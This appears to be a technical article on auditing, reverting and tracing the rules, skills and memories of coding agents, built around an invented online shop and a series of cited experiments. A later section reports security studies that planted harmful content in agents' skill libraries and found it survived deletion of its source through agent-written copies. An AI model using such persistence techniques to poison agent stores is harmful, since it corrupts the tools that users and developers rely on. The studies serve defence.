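Entire, a company founded by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, stores the user's conversation with the coding agent. Its command-line tool installs hooks in the agent that run when a session starts, when the user sends a prompt and when the agent finishes its turn. When someone commits, the tool adds a trailer with an ID to the commit message and saves a record under that ID, containing the prompts, the transcript with every command the agent ran, the list of files it touched and the number of tokens it used. Entire calls this record a checkpoint,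 but it holds a session's history, not a snapshot of the project's files. According to Entire's *Checkpoint storage*, the tool keeps the records in the same repository as the code, outside its source branches, and pushes them with the code by default.

In *Entire.io Hands-On*, Dwyer gives an example of what such a record adds. Dwyer had Claude Code build a small web application and then asked it to create a user account. The resulting commit changed six lines in three files, and its message described two bug fixes without mentioning the account. The record shows that the server failed to start three times, and that the agent traced the crash to an outdated password library and then found a second bug. The work took 80 calls to the model. An auditor with only the commit could not have known what prompted the fixes.

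The link between a commit and its record depends on how the team merges. Entire stores the link in a trailer, which is part of the commit message and survives most rewriting. It chose trailers over notes, Git's built-in way to annotate commits, because notes attach to a commit's hash, which changes whenever someone rewrites the commit, and because an ordinary push doesn't include them. However, in *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, Danjou points out that when a team squashes five commits into one, their trailers disappear. The five records still exist, but the merged commit no longer points to them, so a team that squashes would have to copy the trailers into the new message.

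The tool also has an experimental command that traces a line of code or AGENTS.md to the prompt and session behind it. The command uses git blame to find the commit that introduced the line. Entire warns that a line edited by hand within an agent's commit is still attributed to the agent.

### Privacy and size

Anyone who can read the repository can read its session records, and in a public repository that means everyone. Entire removes secrets it recognises before writing a record, but describes this as "a safety net rather than a guarantee". Short passwords can get through, and the tool doesn't scan images. A password that Dwyer typed into a prompt appeared word for word in the stored session data.

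Dwyer tested an early version of Entire and found a worse leak. During a session, Entire keeps temporary snapshots of the working folder on local branches, and one snapshot contained an API key from a file excluded by the project's .gitignore. According to the current documentation, snapshots now omit ignored files. They still contain the source code unchanged, including any secrets in tracked files, so Entire does not push them and tells users not to push them manually. A team can also send the session records to a separate private repository or keep them on the developer's machine. Keeping them local protects privacy best, but colleagues then can't follow the links.

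Transcripts take up far more space than code. In Dwyer's project, the transcript stored with the first commit was 49 kilobytes and the one with the fourth was 1.2 megabytes. Git's data folder grew from 280 kilobytes to 1.5 megabytes over those four commits. At that rate, a thousand commits would add about 300 megabytes, though one toy project is a poor basis for an estimate. Danjou noted that Entire's early version kept every session on a shared branch indefinitely, including those from abandoned work. Entire has since changed its default storage to keep pushes and reads fast as records accumulate, but this doesn't reduce the amount of data.

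### Writing the reason into the commit message

*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes a much smaller record. An agent would write its reasons into each commit message as trailers. `Constraint` lists conditions that shaped the decision, `Rejected` lists the alternatives and why the agent dismissed them, and `Tested` and `Not-tested` list what it did and did not verify. Other trailers give the agent's confidence, the reach of the change and how easily someone could reverse it. `Directive` holds an instruction for whoever edits the code next. In Stetsenko's example, the message for a commit that handles expired logins records that a security policy ruled out longer-lived logins. It also includes a warning not to narrow the error handling before checking how the login service behaves.

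The format needs only git, and a dozen lines per commit take up almost no space. Private conversations stay out of the repository, but anyone with a copy can read whatever the agent puts in a commit message. A rebase or squash can alter the recorded reasons, as it can any commit message, although Stetsenko describes them as permanently attached to the change.

A summary can be wrong if its writer misunderstood what happened. In the shop example, the agent believed that the payment tests failed at random, but the test server was down. A Lore message would probably have recorded this belief as a constraint. A `Tested` line saying that the agent had run the suite once might have made a reviewer suspicious. The transcript would have contained the connection errors, from which someone could see the mistake. Stetsenko concedes that Lore doesn't solve the problem of trust and claims only that it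 makes trust auditable.

The `Directive` trailer complicates rollback more than the other trailers do because it is itself a lesson for later agents. A directive stays in the history after its commit is reverted, like a withdrawn note in Rahn's memory repository, and agents using Lore are meant to query that history before they edit code. The query tool would have to recognise reverted commits and leave out their directives.

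There is no evidence yet on whether Lore helps. Stetsenko suggests a six-month comparison of two teams on the same project but has not run it. The comparison would measure, among other things, how often agents propose an approach that someone has already rejected.

### Finding the code written under a bad rule

In this invented example, a commit to the shop's repository adds the rule "Skip the payment tests; they fail at random" to AGENTS.md, and 40 more commits follow before a developer notices the rule and reverts it. The revert removes the rule from the file, but the team, which has used Entire throughout, still has to find out what the agent built while the rule was in place.

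1. The developer uses blame on the version of AGENTS.md from just before the revert to find the commit that added the rule. `git log` with the option `--ancestry-path` then lists the 40 commits that build on it. The option leaves out work from branches that had not yet picked up the rule.
2. Of the 40 commits, 12 touch the payment code.
3. Nine of the 12 have a trailer that leads to a session record. The developer searches these transcripts for the command that runs the payment tests. Five sessions ran the tests despite the rule, and four did not.
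4. The three commits without a trailer could have come from anywhere, so the developer adds them to the four. The team now has seven commits to review instead of 40.

Before doing any of this, the team should run the payment tests on the current code, which takes minutes and shows whether any existing test fails. But an agent that treats the payment tests as useless is unlikely to have written new ones, so the rewritten refund code may pass only because no test covers it. The team can use the list of seven commits to find untested changes.

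The four transcripts also show which files the agent wrote outside the repository, so searching them for the memory folder's path would find any note about flaky tests that the agent saved there as well.

The 40 commits don't include those on branches that picked up the rule but merged after the revert, so the developer should check those branches separately. They may include work from a session that began before the rule was added and never loaded it, so the developer should also compare each session's start time with the date of the rule. Even a session that loaded the rule may have skipped the tests for another reason, such as a change that seemed too small to test. The records show which code the agent wrote while the rule was in force, but finding out whether the rule caused the agent to skip tests would take repeated runs with and without it.

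## Experiments on adding, removing and restoring written rules

Wang and colleagues made repeated runs of this kind in the experimental part of their study of skill histories. They took rules that maintainers had added to or deleted from skills and measured how models behaved with each version of the file.

### From a revision to a test

Wang and colleagues searched the revisions for added lines that gave an instruction and named a command, a file path or an identifier. For each such rule, a language model wrote a probe, which is a realistic request that needs the rule but doesn't mention it. The model also copied from the rule the exact text that a compliant answer would have to contain.

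One probe comes from note-organizer, the skill for filing notes. Its later version requires the agent to read `knowledge/projects/_index.md`. The probe asks the model to save a note about a marketing strategy in the right project folder, and an answer passes if it contains the path of that index file. Sixteen models each gave five answers under each of three conditions. In the "none" condition, the model saw only the skill's name and description. In the "old" and "new" conditions, it also saw the body of the skill's first or last version, respectively. In the "new" condition, 43 of the 80 answers passed, and no answers passed in the other two.

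For each condition, the researchers calculated the share of passing answers on every probe and averaged these shares over all the probes. The effect of a revision is the difference between two such averages on the same probes:

ΔE = E_new − E_old

A ΔE of +0.41 means that 41 more answers in every hundred complied with the rule. ΔE is cruder than the earlier distance δ because it depends only on whether each answer passes. If δ compares the probabilities of whole answers, its average over the probes is at least the size of ΔE, apart from sampling error. So a large ΔE shows that behaviour changed, but behaviour can also change when ΔE is zero.

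### What an added rule changes

All 16 open-weight models complied more often with the new version. Over 300 probes, their average compliance rose from about 25 to 66 per cent, a ΔE of +0.41, and the individual models gained between 0.34 and 0.45. Five closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI gained 0.42 to 0.45 on a smaller set of probes. Two people judged a sample of the open models' answers without knowing which model or version had produced them. The gain estimated from their labels was larger, about 0.52, because the text check missed some answers that followed the rule in different wording.

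A revision usually changes more than one line, so the researchers tested the rule line alone on four models. Adding only that line to the old version produced about two thirds of the full effect, while unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect. Most of the gain came from rules that named a command or path the old version hadn't mentioned. When the old version already contained the command or path, compliance started at 61 per cent and rose by only 8 percentage points. Revisions that changed only prose or examples barely affected compliance with the skill's existing rules. A developer searching the log for the commit that changed an agent's behaviour could therefore start with the lines that introduce a new command or path.

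Newer models responded to added rules much as older ones did. In 12 comparisons between successive releases of the same model family, from December 2023 to February 2026, the researchers found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Given the data, a difference larger than 0.077, about a fifth of the main effect, is unlikely. A team therefore can't count on a model upgrade to make a bad rule harmless.

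However, 13 of the 16 open models have nine billion parameters or fewer, and none of the 21 models tested used a thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. Commercial coding agents typically run larger models with reasoning switched on, and those may follow rules differently.

The rules were also unusually easy to check. Only 17 per cent of the candidates produced a usable probe, and prohibitions and conditional rules dropped out more often than others. The online shop's wrong rule, "Skip the payment tests; they fail at random", is a prohibition, so the experiment covers its type poorly.

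Every request in the experiment needed its rule, but ordinary tasks often don't. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 25 per cent of later commits in a rule's area need that rule (95 per cent confidence interval: 14 to 40). If the rule has no effect on the rest, the average gain in single answers would be about 0.10 instead of 0.41. Removing a rule would also change most tasks very little, so checking a handful of ordinary tasks after a revert could easily miss the ones it does change.

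### Agents that run commands

A model that names the right command in an answer may not run it when working as an agent. Wang and colleagues therefore built 80 tasks from 57 repositories and gave them to four agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the repository and no network access. All four ran in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, for up to 12 steps. The researchers recorded whether the agent took the required action, such as running the command or opening the file named in the rule.

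The three percentages in each row of the table are the shares of runs in which the agent took the required action when the harness put the skill text in the prompt. The last two columns give the gain from the old version to the new one, first with the skill text in the prompt and then with the agent deciding whether to open the file.

| Model | Name and description only | Old version | New version | Gain, body in prompt | Gain, agent decides |
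|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 32% | 42% | 58% | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 40% | 42% | 62% | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Devstral Small | 34% | 44% | 80% | +0.36 | +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 62% | 81% | +0.19 | +0.19 |

The quality of the finished work improved less clearly. Annotators who did not know the model or version judged results from three of the agents. The share they judged correct rose by 0.10 on average. For Sonnet 4.5 alone it rose by 0.06, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

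The last column is closest to how commercial tools work. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the body of a skill enters Claude Code's context only when Claude or the user invokes it, and the description helps Claude decide when to do so. With this arrangement, the average gain in the sandbox fell from 0.23 to 0.12, so the agents kept about 51 per cent of it (confidence interval 28 to 75 per cent).

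Sonnet 4.5 kept its whole gain, and the three open models kept about 38 per cent of theirs. Sonnet and the larger Qwen model both opened the skill file in almost nine out of ten runs, so failing to open it doesn't explain the difference between them. The sandbox displayed only the first and last 2,000 characters of a command's output, which hid the new rule in about 30 per cent of reads. A harness that shows whole files would probably preserve more of the gain.

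A reverted skill is harder to test than a reverted line in an instruction file, because the harness loads the instruction file every time but loads skills only on demand. If an agent behaves the same before and after the revert, it may never have opened the skill. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports that an agent left to decide for itself never opened the skill in 75 runs on one benchmark. On another benchmark, it opened two skills that shared one description in 21 and 37 of 120 runs, and two skills written by a different method in 67 and 79. The paper attributes these differences largely to the description. A commit that edits only a description may therefore determine whether the rest of the skill has any effect, so reviewers shouldn't treat it as a documentation change.

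### What deleting a rule undoes

Wang and colleagues built another 245 probes around rules that maintainers had deleted. Deleting a rule lowered compliance by 0.27 to 0.33 on each of eight open models, about three quarters as much as adding a rule raised it. The probes tested single answers, without tools or a repository.

This is the closest evidence on reverting. The missing quarter arises because the effects of adding and deleting come from different rules in different files, not because the models remembered the deleted rules. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so an exact revert of an added rule would have returned compliance to its old rate, apart from chance. The deletion test is still useful to a team that withdraws a rule from a file that has since changed in other ways.

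The effect of deleting a rule depended partly on why it was deleted. Removing a duplicate lowered compliance by only 0.12, since the rule still appeared elsewhere in the skill. When maintainers had replaced the rule with another, compliance with the old rule fell by 0.58, presumably because the new rule required something else. Both figures are exploratory, based on 27 and 24 cases respectively.

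Agents sometimes do what a rule requires without having read it. In the sandbox, agents that saw only a skill's name and description still took the required action in 32 to 49 per cent of runs. The relevant command, file or identifier existed in every repository, and agents with the old version often came across it in the output of their own commands. After a revert, an agent can also pick up a practice from the surrounding code.

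The shop's developer should therefore search the other instruction files and skills for "payment tests" before reverting the wrong rule. Removing the rule only from AGENTS.md may change little if a release skill repeats it. The developer could also write a replacement, such as "Run the payment tests; start the test server first". The larger drop for replaced rules is consistent with writing a replacement, but maintainers chose which rules to replace, so the figures can't show that replacing a given rule works better than deleting it.

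Some rules appear to have no effect. Wang and colleagues found that for one in five combinations of a rule and a model, the new version lengthened the prompt without detectably changing compliance. Claude Code's `/doctor` command helps identify candidates for deletion by listing skills that nobody uses. *Cortex* (2026) describes a system for adding and pruning a coding agent's skills and rules, with a safeguard against deleting useful ones. Its pruning command runs the tasks where an item can load, once with the item and once without it, and keeps the item if fewer runs succeed without it. The command also keeps any item that was never used in the runs and marks it "unmeasured", which protects rarely needed skills, such as one for a job that comes up twice a year.

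Likewise, if no test task triggers a bad rule, getting the same results before and after removing it doesn't show whether the revert worked.

### Gains, losses and the influence of descriptions

Removing a skill also removes its benefits. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents with and without skill libraries on 486 office tasks, which involved answering questions about financial documents and editing spreadsheets. It tested three combinations of model and harness, with three libraries for each, in 5,832 runs. Across all comparisons, agents with skills solved 553 tasks that they had failed without them, and failed 324 that they had solved without them. These regressions offset 59 per cent of the gains. Removing the libraries would recover the 324 successes but lose the 553, so a team that looked only at the average pass rate after a rollback would miss most of what changed.

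Chance inflates both counts, because the researchers ran each task only once per condition. If an agent solves a task half the time and the skills do nothing, it will still pass without skills and fail with them in a quarter of paired runs, and do the opposite in another quarter. Adding the same amount to both counts moves their ratio towards 100 per cent, so 59 per cent is probably too high. The tasks also aren't coding tasks, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the result as only directional evidence about coding agents' skills.

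Tank and Nama also looked at cases in which the agent's result changed although it had seen only the skills' names and descriptions and had never opened the body of a skill. They attribute 14 of the 81 regressions on the financial questions and 70 of the 243 on the spreadsheets to descriptions. In one case, the agent had to calculate an average rate of customs duty. It gave the correct answer of 37.7 per cent without skills, but 38.757 per cent with each of the three libraries. All three libraries had descriptions containing the word "revised", which may have led the agent to a later revision of the figures.

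This explanation is plausible, but the agent may usually get this question wrong and have been lucky in its one run without skills.

The same wrong answer would then appear under all three libraries even if the descriptions had no influence. The libraries also aren't fully independent, because all three came from the same list of earlier failures. Tank and Nama call for a test that compares no library, descriptions only, and descriptions with bodies available.

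The evidence that descriptions help has similar weaknesses. With OpenAI's Codex and a small GPT model, the agent opened a skill file on no more than 1 per cent of the spreadsheet tasks. It gained 28 to 30 tasks per library and lost 23 to 27, which is close to what chance would produce. One library for the MiniMax model provides stronger evidence, with 62 gains and 35 losses, and the agent opened no skill in 52 of the gains. But this result is no longer significant after correcting for the study's 18 comparisons. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) reports a planned comparison between a description alone and a full skill, but eight runs per condition were too few to settle the question.

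There is better evidence that the descriptions of unused skills can keep an agent from opening the skill it needs. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) used SkillsBench, a collection of tasks that come with relevant skills and automatic checks. They added irrelevant skills to the library without changing the tasks or the relevant skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills added, agents opened 27.4 per cent of the relevant skills, down from 73.6 per cent.

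On ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced the irrelevant descriptions with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of relevant skills that agents opened rose from 18.3 to 63.3 per cent, so agents had missed relevant skills mainly because of the meaning of the irrelevant descriptions, not the length of the list. The effect is much smaller in small libraries. With ten irrelevant skills, agents still opened about 68 per cent of the relevant ones. Among the open-source projects that Galster and colleagues studied, those with any skills had about four each.

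Removing hundreds of unused skills may therefore lead the agent to open the remaining ones more often, including a bad one it had been ignoring.

### Disabling a skill or deleting it

If descriptions can influence an agent, it matters how a team takes a skill out of use. Telling the agent not to use the skill, or reverting the instructions in SKILL.md but keeping the header with the name and description, leaves the description in the context. Claude Code also has a `skillOverrides` setting, and SkillsMP, an online directory of skills, lists what each value of that setting hides.

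| Change | What Claude sees in its list of skills | In the user's command menu? |
|---|---|---|
| Revert the body, keep the header | Name and description | Yes |
| Set to `name-only` | Name | Yes |
| Set to `user-invocable-only` | Nothing | Yes |
| Set to `off` | Nothing | No |
| Delete the skill's folder | Nothing, unless another copy loads | No |

If the setting is in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a personal file, a colleague's agent may keep using the skill. For a whole team, adding `disable-model-invocation: true` to the header of the SKILL.md file is better. This hides the skill from Claude but keeps its text available for an audit, and because the file is in the repository, git records who disabled the skill and when.

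Deleting a project skill doesn't always stop the agent from using it. According to Anthropic, a personal skill takes precedence over a project skill of the same name, so a developer with a personal copy won't notice that the team has reverted the project's version. If a separate git worktree has no `.claude/skills` folder at its root, recent versions of Claude Code load the project skills from the main checkout instead. A developer who deletes the project's only skill in a worktree, to see how the agent behaves without it, may therefore still be testing the agent with the skill. The test should also start in a new session, because a skill that Claude has already opened stays in the conversation.

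Once an agent has read both a skill's description and its body, the description matters no more than the body. *Skill Use or Skill Theater?* (2026) reports experiments on logic and mathematics questions in which researchers swapped one or the other. On the logic questions, one model gained 17 percentage points from the correct skill, 16 from the same instructions under a different name, and 1 from different instructions under the original name. Three other models gained little or nothing from the correct skill.

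### Restoring lost content

Sometimes the problem is a good rule that has disappeared. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models expert-written skills and asked each model to find problems and improve the text, 30 times in a row. The models had no tasks, test results or judgements to guide them, and each rewrite replaced the one before. The same models then worked as agents with the rewritten skills.

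On the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 14.6 percentage points, and the first rewrite accounted for 7.1 of those points. Only some of these tasks involve software engineering; others come from fields such as natural science, finance and office work. Accuracy also fell on two non-coding benchmarks, by 14.7 points on LogicBench, which tests logical reasoning, and by 11.1 points on MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations. After these drops, accuracy with the skills was about the same as with no skill, or slightly lower.

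To find out what the models had discarded, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They then split the expert's text into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and code blocks. The models had mainly dropped items they would not have written themselves. Averaged over the models and benchmarks, 84.2 per cent of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills survived the 30 rewrites, compared with 23.1 per cent of the items that appeared in none.

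The researchers next put lost items back into the rewritten skills, after removing sentences that conflicted with them.

| Version of the skill | Average pass rate on SkillsBench |
|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
| After 30 rewrites | 25.7% |
| Lost items restored that the model had also written at least once itself | 30.1% |
| Lost items restored that the model had never written itself | 34.5% |
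| All lost items restored | 35.8% |

Restoring everything recovered 10.2 points, or about 70 per cent of the loss. The other 4.4 points must come from chance or from remaining differences in the text, such as reworded items, additions by the models and the order of the parts. Restoring the whole original file from git would have removed those differences too, so the pass rate should have returned to its old level, apart from chance.

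In this experiment, restoring the old file would have worked better than repairing the new one, partly because the models rewrote the skills blindly and their changes, unlike the later commits in the shop example, added little worth keeping.

Most of these figures come from one run per task, but the researchers repeated the SkillsBench tests for two models. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the rewritten skills did worse than the originals in all 16 full repetitions. The pass rate with the original skills still had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across repetitions, so a team that ran its tests only once after a restoration could easily mistake chance for recovery.

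The amount of deleted text is a poor guide to what a team should restore. In a separate test with two models, Guo and colleagues deleted slightly less than a quarter of each original skill. When they removed only items that the model never wrote itself, the pass rate fell by 4.6 points on average. When they removed the same number of words from the other items, it rose by 0.6 points. The two deletions would look about the same size in a diff. A reviewer could use the researchers' method to find which deleted lines a model is unlikely to supply on its own, which takes 21 model calls per skill.

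The models rarely restored the items they lost. Among items lost in the first rewrite, only 6 per cent of those that the model never wrote itself were back after 30 rounds, compared with 30 per cent of the others. An agent such as Hermes, which keeps its skills outside the project's repository, could lose an expert's instructions in this way, and git would have no earlier version to restore.

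## Experiments on removing a lesson after the agent has built on it

Wang and colleagues tested rules in fixed files, and nothing the models wrote went back into a library. An agent that keeps learning reads its old lessons while it writes new ones. If the online shop's agent wrongly concludes that the payment tests fail at random, the mistake can spread in four steps:

1. The agent saves a note about it.
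2. On a later task, the agent retrieves the note.
3. During that task it writes a skill for publishing a release. Because of the note, the skill leaves out the payment tests.
4. It saves the skill. Later tasks load it, and the agent may write more lessons with the skill in its context.

The release skill is a derived lesson, meaning one the agent wrote while an earlier lesson was in its context. A lesson's descendants are all the lessons derived from it, directly or through other lessons. If a developer deletes the note, the release skill still leaves out the payment tests, and its text might not mention the note.

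### Ordinary mistakes in a growing library

In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much removing the original bad skills restores performance. Their agent worked on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark in which an agent uses a real command line inside an isolated container and a program checks the result. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted every task three times, and a model then wrote new skills from the records of those attempts. The researchers planted nothing harmful, but they added every new skill to the library and put the whole library in the agent's context for the next round.

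| Library | Skills | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Three hand-written skills | 3 | 46% |
| Round 1 | 35 | 48% |
| Round 2 | 68 | 60% |
| Round 3 | 105 | 62% |
| Round 4 | 141 | 52% |
| Round 5 | 179 | 50% |

The pass rate fell by 12.3 percentage points from round 3 to round 5. Shang and colleagues then removed eight skills they had identified as the harmful sources, which recovered 1.7 points, or 14 per cent of the loss. Removing the descendants of those eight as well recovered 6.7 points, just over half of the loss. They call this second cleanup an oracle because existing skill libraries don't record which skills the agent had in context when it wrote a new one.

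In one case, the agent wrote a skill for resolving git conflicts in round 3, then derived two more from it in round 4, for merging and rebasing branches. After the researchers removed the original, the two derived skills stayed in the library, and the agent kept failing four of seven git tasks from a separate test set. The failures alone don't prove that the two skills caused them, since an agent can fail hard git tasks for other reasons.

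These differences are small for an experiment of this size. With 150 attempts per condition, 1.7 points is two or three attempts, and the further 5 points are seven or eight. The 95 per cent confidence interval around a single pass rate is about 30 points wide. Round 3 is the reference because it had the highest score, so part of the drop from it is probably chance. The results are consistent with mistakes persisting in derived skills, but they are too imprecise to estimate what share of the damage a cleanup usually repairs.

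A team that had committed the library after every round could restore the 105 skills from round 3. The same agent with the same context should then solve about 62 per cent of these tasks again, apart from chance, compared with 56.7 per cent after the full cleanup. Shang and colleagues' conclusion that no later operation can reverse the damage is therefore too strong, though it may be true of deleting skills one by one.

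Restoring round 3 would discard the 74 skills added since. They seem to have done more harm than good on these tasks, but may help on others. On 200 short tasks that each needed a single shell command, the success rate rose from 57.5 per cent with the three hand-written skills to 65.5 per cent with the full library of 179. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the last 74 skills.

Zhou and colleagues cite this study when they recommend that checkpoints preserve the lineage of updates and that researchers measure how well rollback works.

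### Planted content after its source is gone

Two security studies put harmful content into an agent's store on purpose, removed the original, and checked what remained.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, tested six models on 153 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. The agents wrote small programs, called skills, and kept them in a library. After an initial round, the researchers withdrew the planted skills and followed the library for five more rounds, replacing half of its entries with fresh ones each round. They counted the tasks in which an agent wrote a new skill containing the planted content.

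This share rose to 68 per cent by the fifth round with Qwen3, even though the agent had written every remaining copy itself. It rose by about 5 points to 29.4 per cent with Gemma4, held steady with Devstral, and declined slowly with GPT-OSS. It returned to the baseline immediately with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax.

The difference depended largely on whether later tasks still retrieved the copies. Qwen3 and Gemma4 had written general-purpose skills, which the agents kept retrieving on unrelated tasks at a rate of about 65 per cent. DeepSeek and MiniMax had written task-specific skills, whose retrieval rate fell to zero. DeepSeek's copies stopped spreading even though it had copied the planted content more often than any other model.

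A team with little time should therefore review the most general derived lessons first, because the agent loads them most often. The team shouldn't assume that narrow lessons have disappeared. The researchers replaced half of the library in every round, but a skill file in a git repository stays until someone deletes it, and one suitable task is enough to bring it back into use.

In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn records of past work into skills and store them separately from the records. They ran the same 25 tasks under three conditions and counted a task as triggered if automatic detectors found a policy violation.

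| Condition | Tasks triggered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bad record in the agent's context | 17 | 68% |
| Agent system selects from skills derived from the records | 10 | 40% |
| Same skills, after deletion of the source records | 8 | 32% |

The derived skills triggered violations less often than the records themselves, but deleting the records made little difference. Ying and colleagues report that 80 per cent of the attacks still worked after the deletion, on eight tasks compared with ten before. Since the deletion left the skill library unchanged, even that drop may be chance. The study used one model and tasks modelled on everyday apps, and the detectors judged the selected skills without anyone carrying out the actions on real services. It supports only the narrow conclusion that deleting a source doesn't delete a skill the agent has already made from it.

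The rates from these two studies don't carry over to honest mistakes, because the researchers designed the planted content to survive being passed on. A wrong note about a test server may spread less, but it can also be harder to find. Wu and colleagues could search new skills for a known pattern, while a lesson that the payment tests are unreliable can affect an agent's work in many ways without the agent ever stating it.

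After an attack, a team will usually accept losing some good lessons to be sure of removing every copy of the bad one. Deleting that broadly after an ordinary mistake may do more harm than the mistake did.

### Lineage as a graph

Finding the descendants of a bad lesson is a graph problem. Each lesson, skill and commit is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if A was in the agent's context when the agent wrote B. For a bad lesson b, the set of descendants is

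D(b) = {v : a path of arrows leads from b to v}

A program can find this set by following the arrows from b, then the arrows from each node it reaches, until it finds no new nodes. Commits belong in the graph because agents also learn from code. If the agent removes the payment tests from a script, a later session may read the script and note that the project doesn't use such tests. The path then runs from the first note through the commit to the second note. The session links described earlier can help find the affected code.

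Some memory systems already record such a graph. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a wrapper of about 140 lines for mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents. During each call, the wrapper lists every memory that mem0 retrieves and any earlier messages that mem0 shows the model, then records them all as parents of every memory that mem0 writes or updates in that call. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) follows the data through more stages, from a memory to the prompt, the model's reply, a tool call, the tool's result and the summary that goes back into memory. By design, it does not trace which words in the context influenced which words in the output.

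An arrow therefore shows that the agent saw a lesson, but not whether the agent used it. If the agent opens the note about payment tests and then writes a rule about date formats, the rule becomes a descendant of the note. *Forget the Lineage* uses the term "forgetting radius" for the memories a deletion removes only because their writer saw the deleted source. The radius is smaller when each memory has few parents.

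The over-count is worst when the harness loads everything. Shang and colleagues also define descendants by context, and their agent had the whole library in context. Taken literally, their definition makes every skill from a later round a descendant of every skill from an earlier one. Similarly, every lesson written after a rule was added to AGENTS.md would descend from that rule. In these cases, the graph contains no more information than the commit dates. The graph narrows the search only for lessons that the agent loads selectively, such as topic files and the bodies of skills. Skill descriptions load in every session, so a team has to decide whether reading one makes a new lesson its descendant.

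The graph can also miss descendants. A wrapper around the memory tool doesn't detect when the agent prints the notes folder with a shell command, or when a developer repeats a note to the agent or pastes it into a document that the agent later reads. *Forget the Lineage* also found that mem0 keeps a second database of raw messages and each memory's history. When a user deletes a memory, mem0 writes the old text into that database. Anything that reads the database can bring the text back without creating an arrow from the deleted memory.

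The links from a note to its parents are also easy to lose when an agent merges several notes into one. If the merged note lists all its parents, tracing and removing what came from a bad one also removes the good material merged with it. If no parents are listed, the bad one can't be traced. Ding and colleagues found that 153 of the 435 works they surveyed deal with provenance, but mostly as logs that nobody updates, and that preserving lineage through such merging is the least developed part of the field.

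*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) studies deleting messages from a model's persistent memory at the user's request. It counts a deletion as correct only if everything the model derived from the message is deleted too. This standard makes sense for private information, since even a harmless-looking summary may reveal it. But someone removing a wrong lesson from a coding agent wants the agent to stop making the mistake, and can keep anything derived from the lesson that doesn't repeat it.

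### Forty later lessons, six of them descendants

In this invented example, the shop keeps each lesson in its own file in the repository's `lessons` folder and commits each one separately. The agent opens only the files it considers relevant, and the harness logs which ones it opens. Lesson 0 is an incorrect note, "The payment tests fail at random; skip them". The agent adds 40 more lessons before a developer notices the mistake. According to the log, six of them build on lesson 0.

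| Lesson | Parent | Content | After retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Release skill without the payment tests | Add the missing step |
| 9 | 0 | "Ignore failed payment tests when reviewing code" | Delete |
| 15 | 0 | "Store amounts of money as whole cents" | Keep |
| 22 | 9 | "Changes to refunds need no new tests" | Delete |
| 31 | 4 | Skill for urgent fixes, with the same steps as the release skill | Add the missing step |
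| 37 | 0 | "Start the test server before running the payment tests" | Keep |

The developer can remove only lesson 0, restore the folder as it was before lesson 0, delete lesson 0 and its six descendants, or retest the descendants one by one.

| Action | Unrelated lessons kept | Sound descendants kept | Descendants still repeating the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert lesson 0 only | 34 of 34 | 2 of 2 | 4 |
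| Restore the old folder | 0 of 34 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Delete lesson 0 and its six descendants | 34 of 34 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Delete lesson 0 and retest the six | 34 of 34 | 2 of 2 | 0, if the tests catch all four |

Restoring the old folder is the only thorough option that needs no lineage, so it works even where the log has gaps. Suppose one of the 34 apparently unrelated lessons came from a session in which the developer told the agent that the payment tests were unreliable. The log shows no arrow for this connection, so both selective methods leave that lesson in place, while restoring the folder removes it. Restoring also removes every other lesson added since. That is reasonable if the team notices the mistake after three lessons, or if the library has become worse overall, as it apparently did in the experiment by Shang and colleagues. After 40 mostly useful lessons, the team would lose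 much more, and the agent may make new mistakes as it relearns them.

Deleting all six takes a minute once the developer has the list. But it also deletes lesson 37, the correction, so the next time the test server is down, the agent could draw the same wrong conclusion. Even when a descendant has inherited the mistake, removing a bad skill with all its descendants can be worse than removing the skill alone, because the other descendants may help the agent more than the faulty one hurts it. Shang and colleagues assume that removing them all is always better in such cases.

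Retesting keeps the most but takes the most work, because the developer has to compare many runs with and without each lesson. If a lesson cuts the share of runs that include the payment tests from 90 to 20 per cent, ten runs with the lesson and ten without will normally show it. If it cuts the share from 90 to 75 per cent, the developer needs about 100 runs of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Testing six lessons at that scale takes about 700 runs, if all six are compared with the same set of runs without any of them. For short notes like lessons 9 and 22, reading the text is quicker.

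The developer also has to decide what happens when the tests are inconclusive. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes a skill as harmful only when the upper confidence bound on its usefulness is below zero. With few runs, the bound stays high, so the skill stays in the library. That rule is fair for a skill nobody has reason to suspect, but it seems safer to keep out a lesson derived from a known mistake until a reader or a test has cleared it.

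Some descendants should be repaired rather than kept unchanged or deleted. The release skill is useful apart from one missing step, so deleting it would make releases worse. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) splits skills that help on some tasks and hurt on others into versions with explicit conditions. It adopts the new versions only if the library then passes at least as many test tasks as before.

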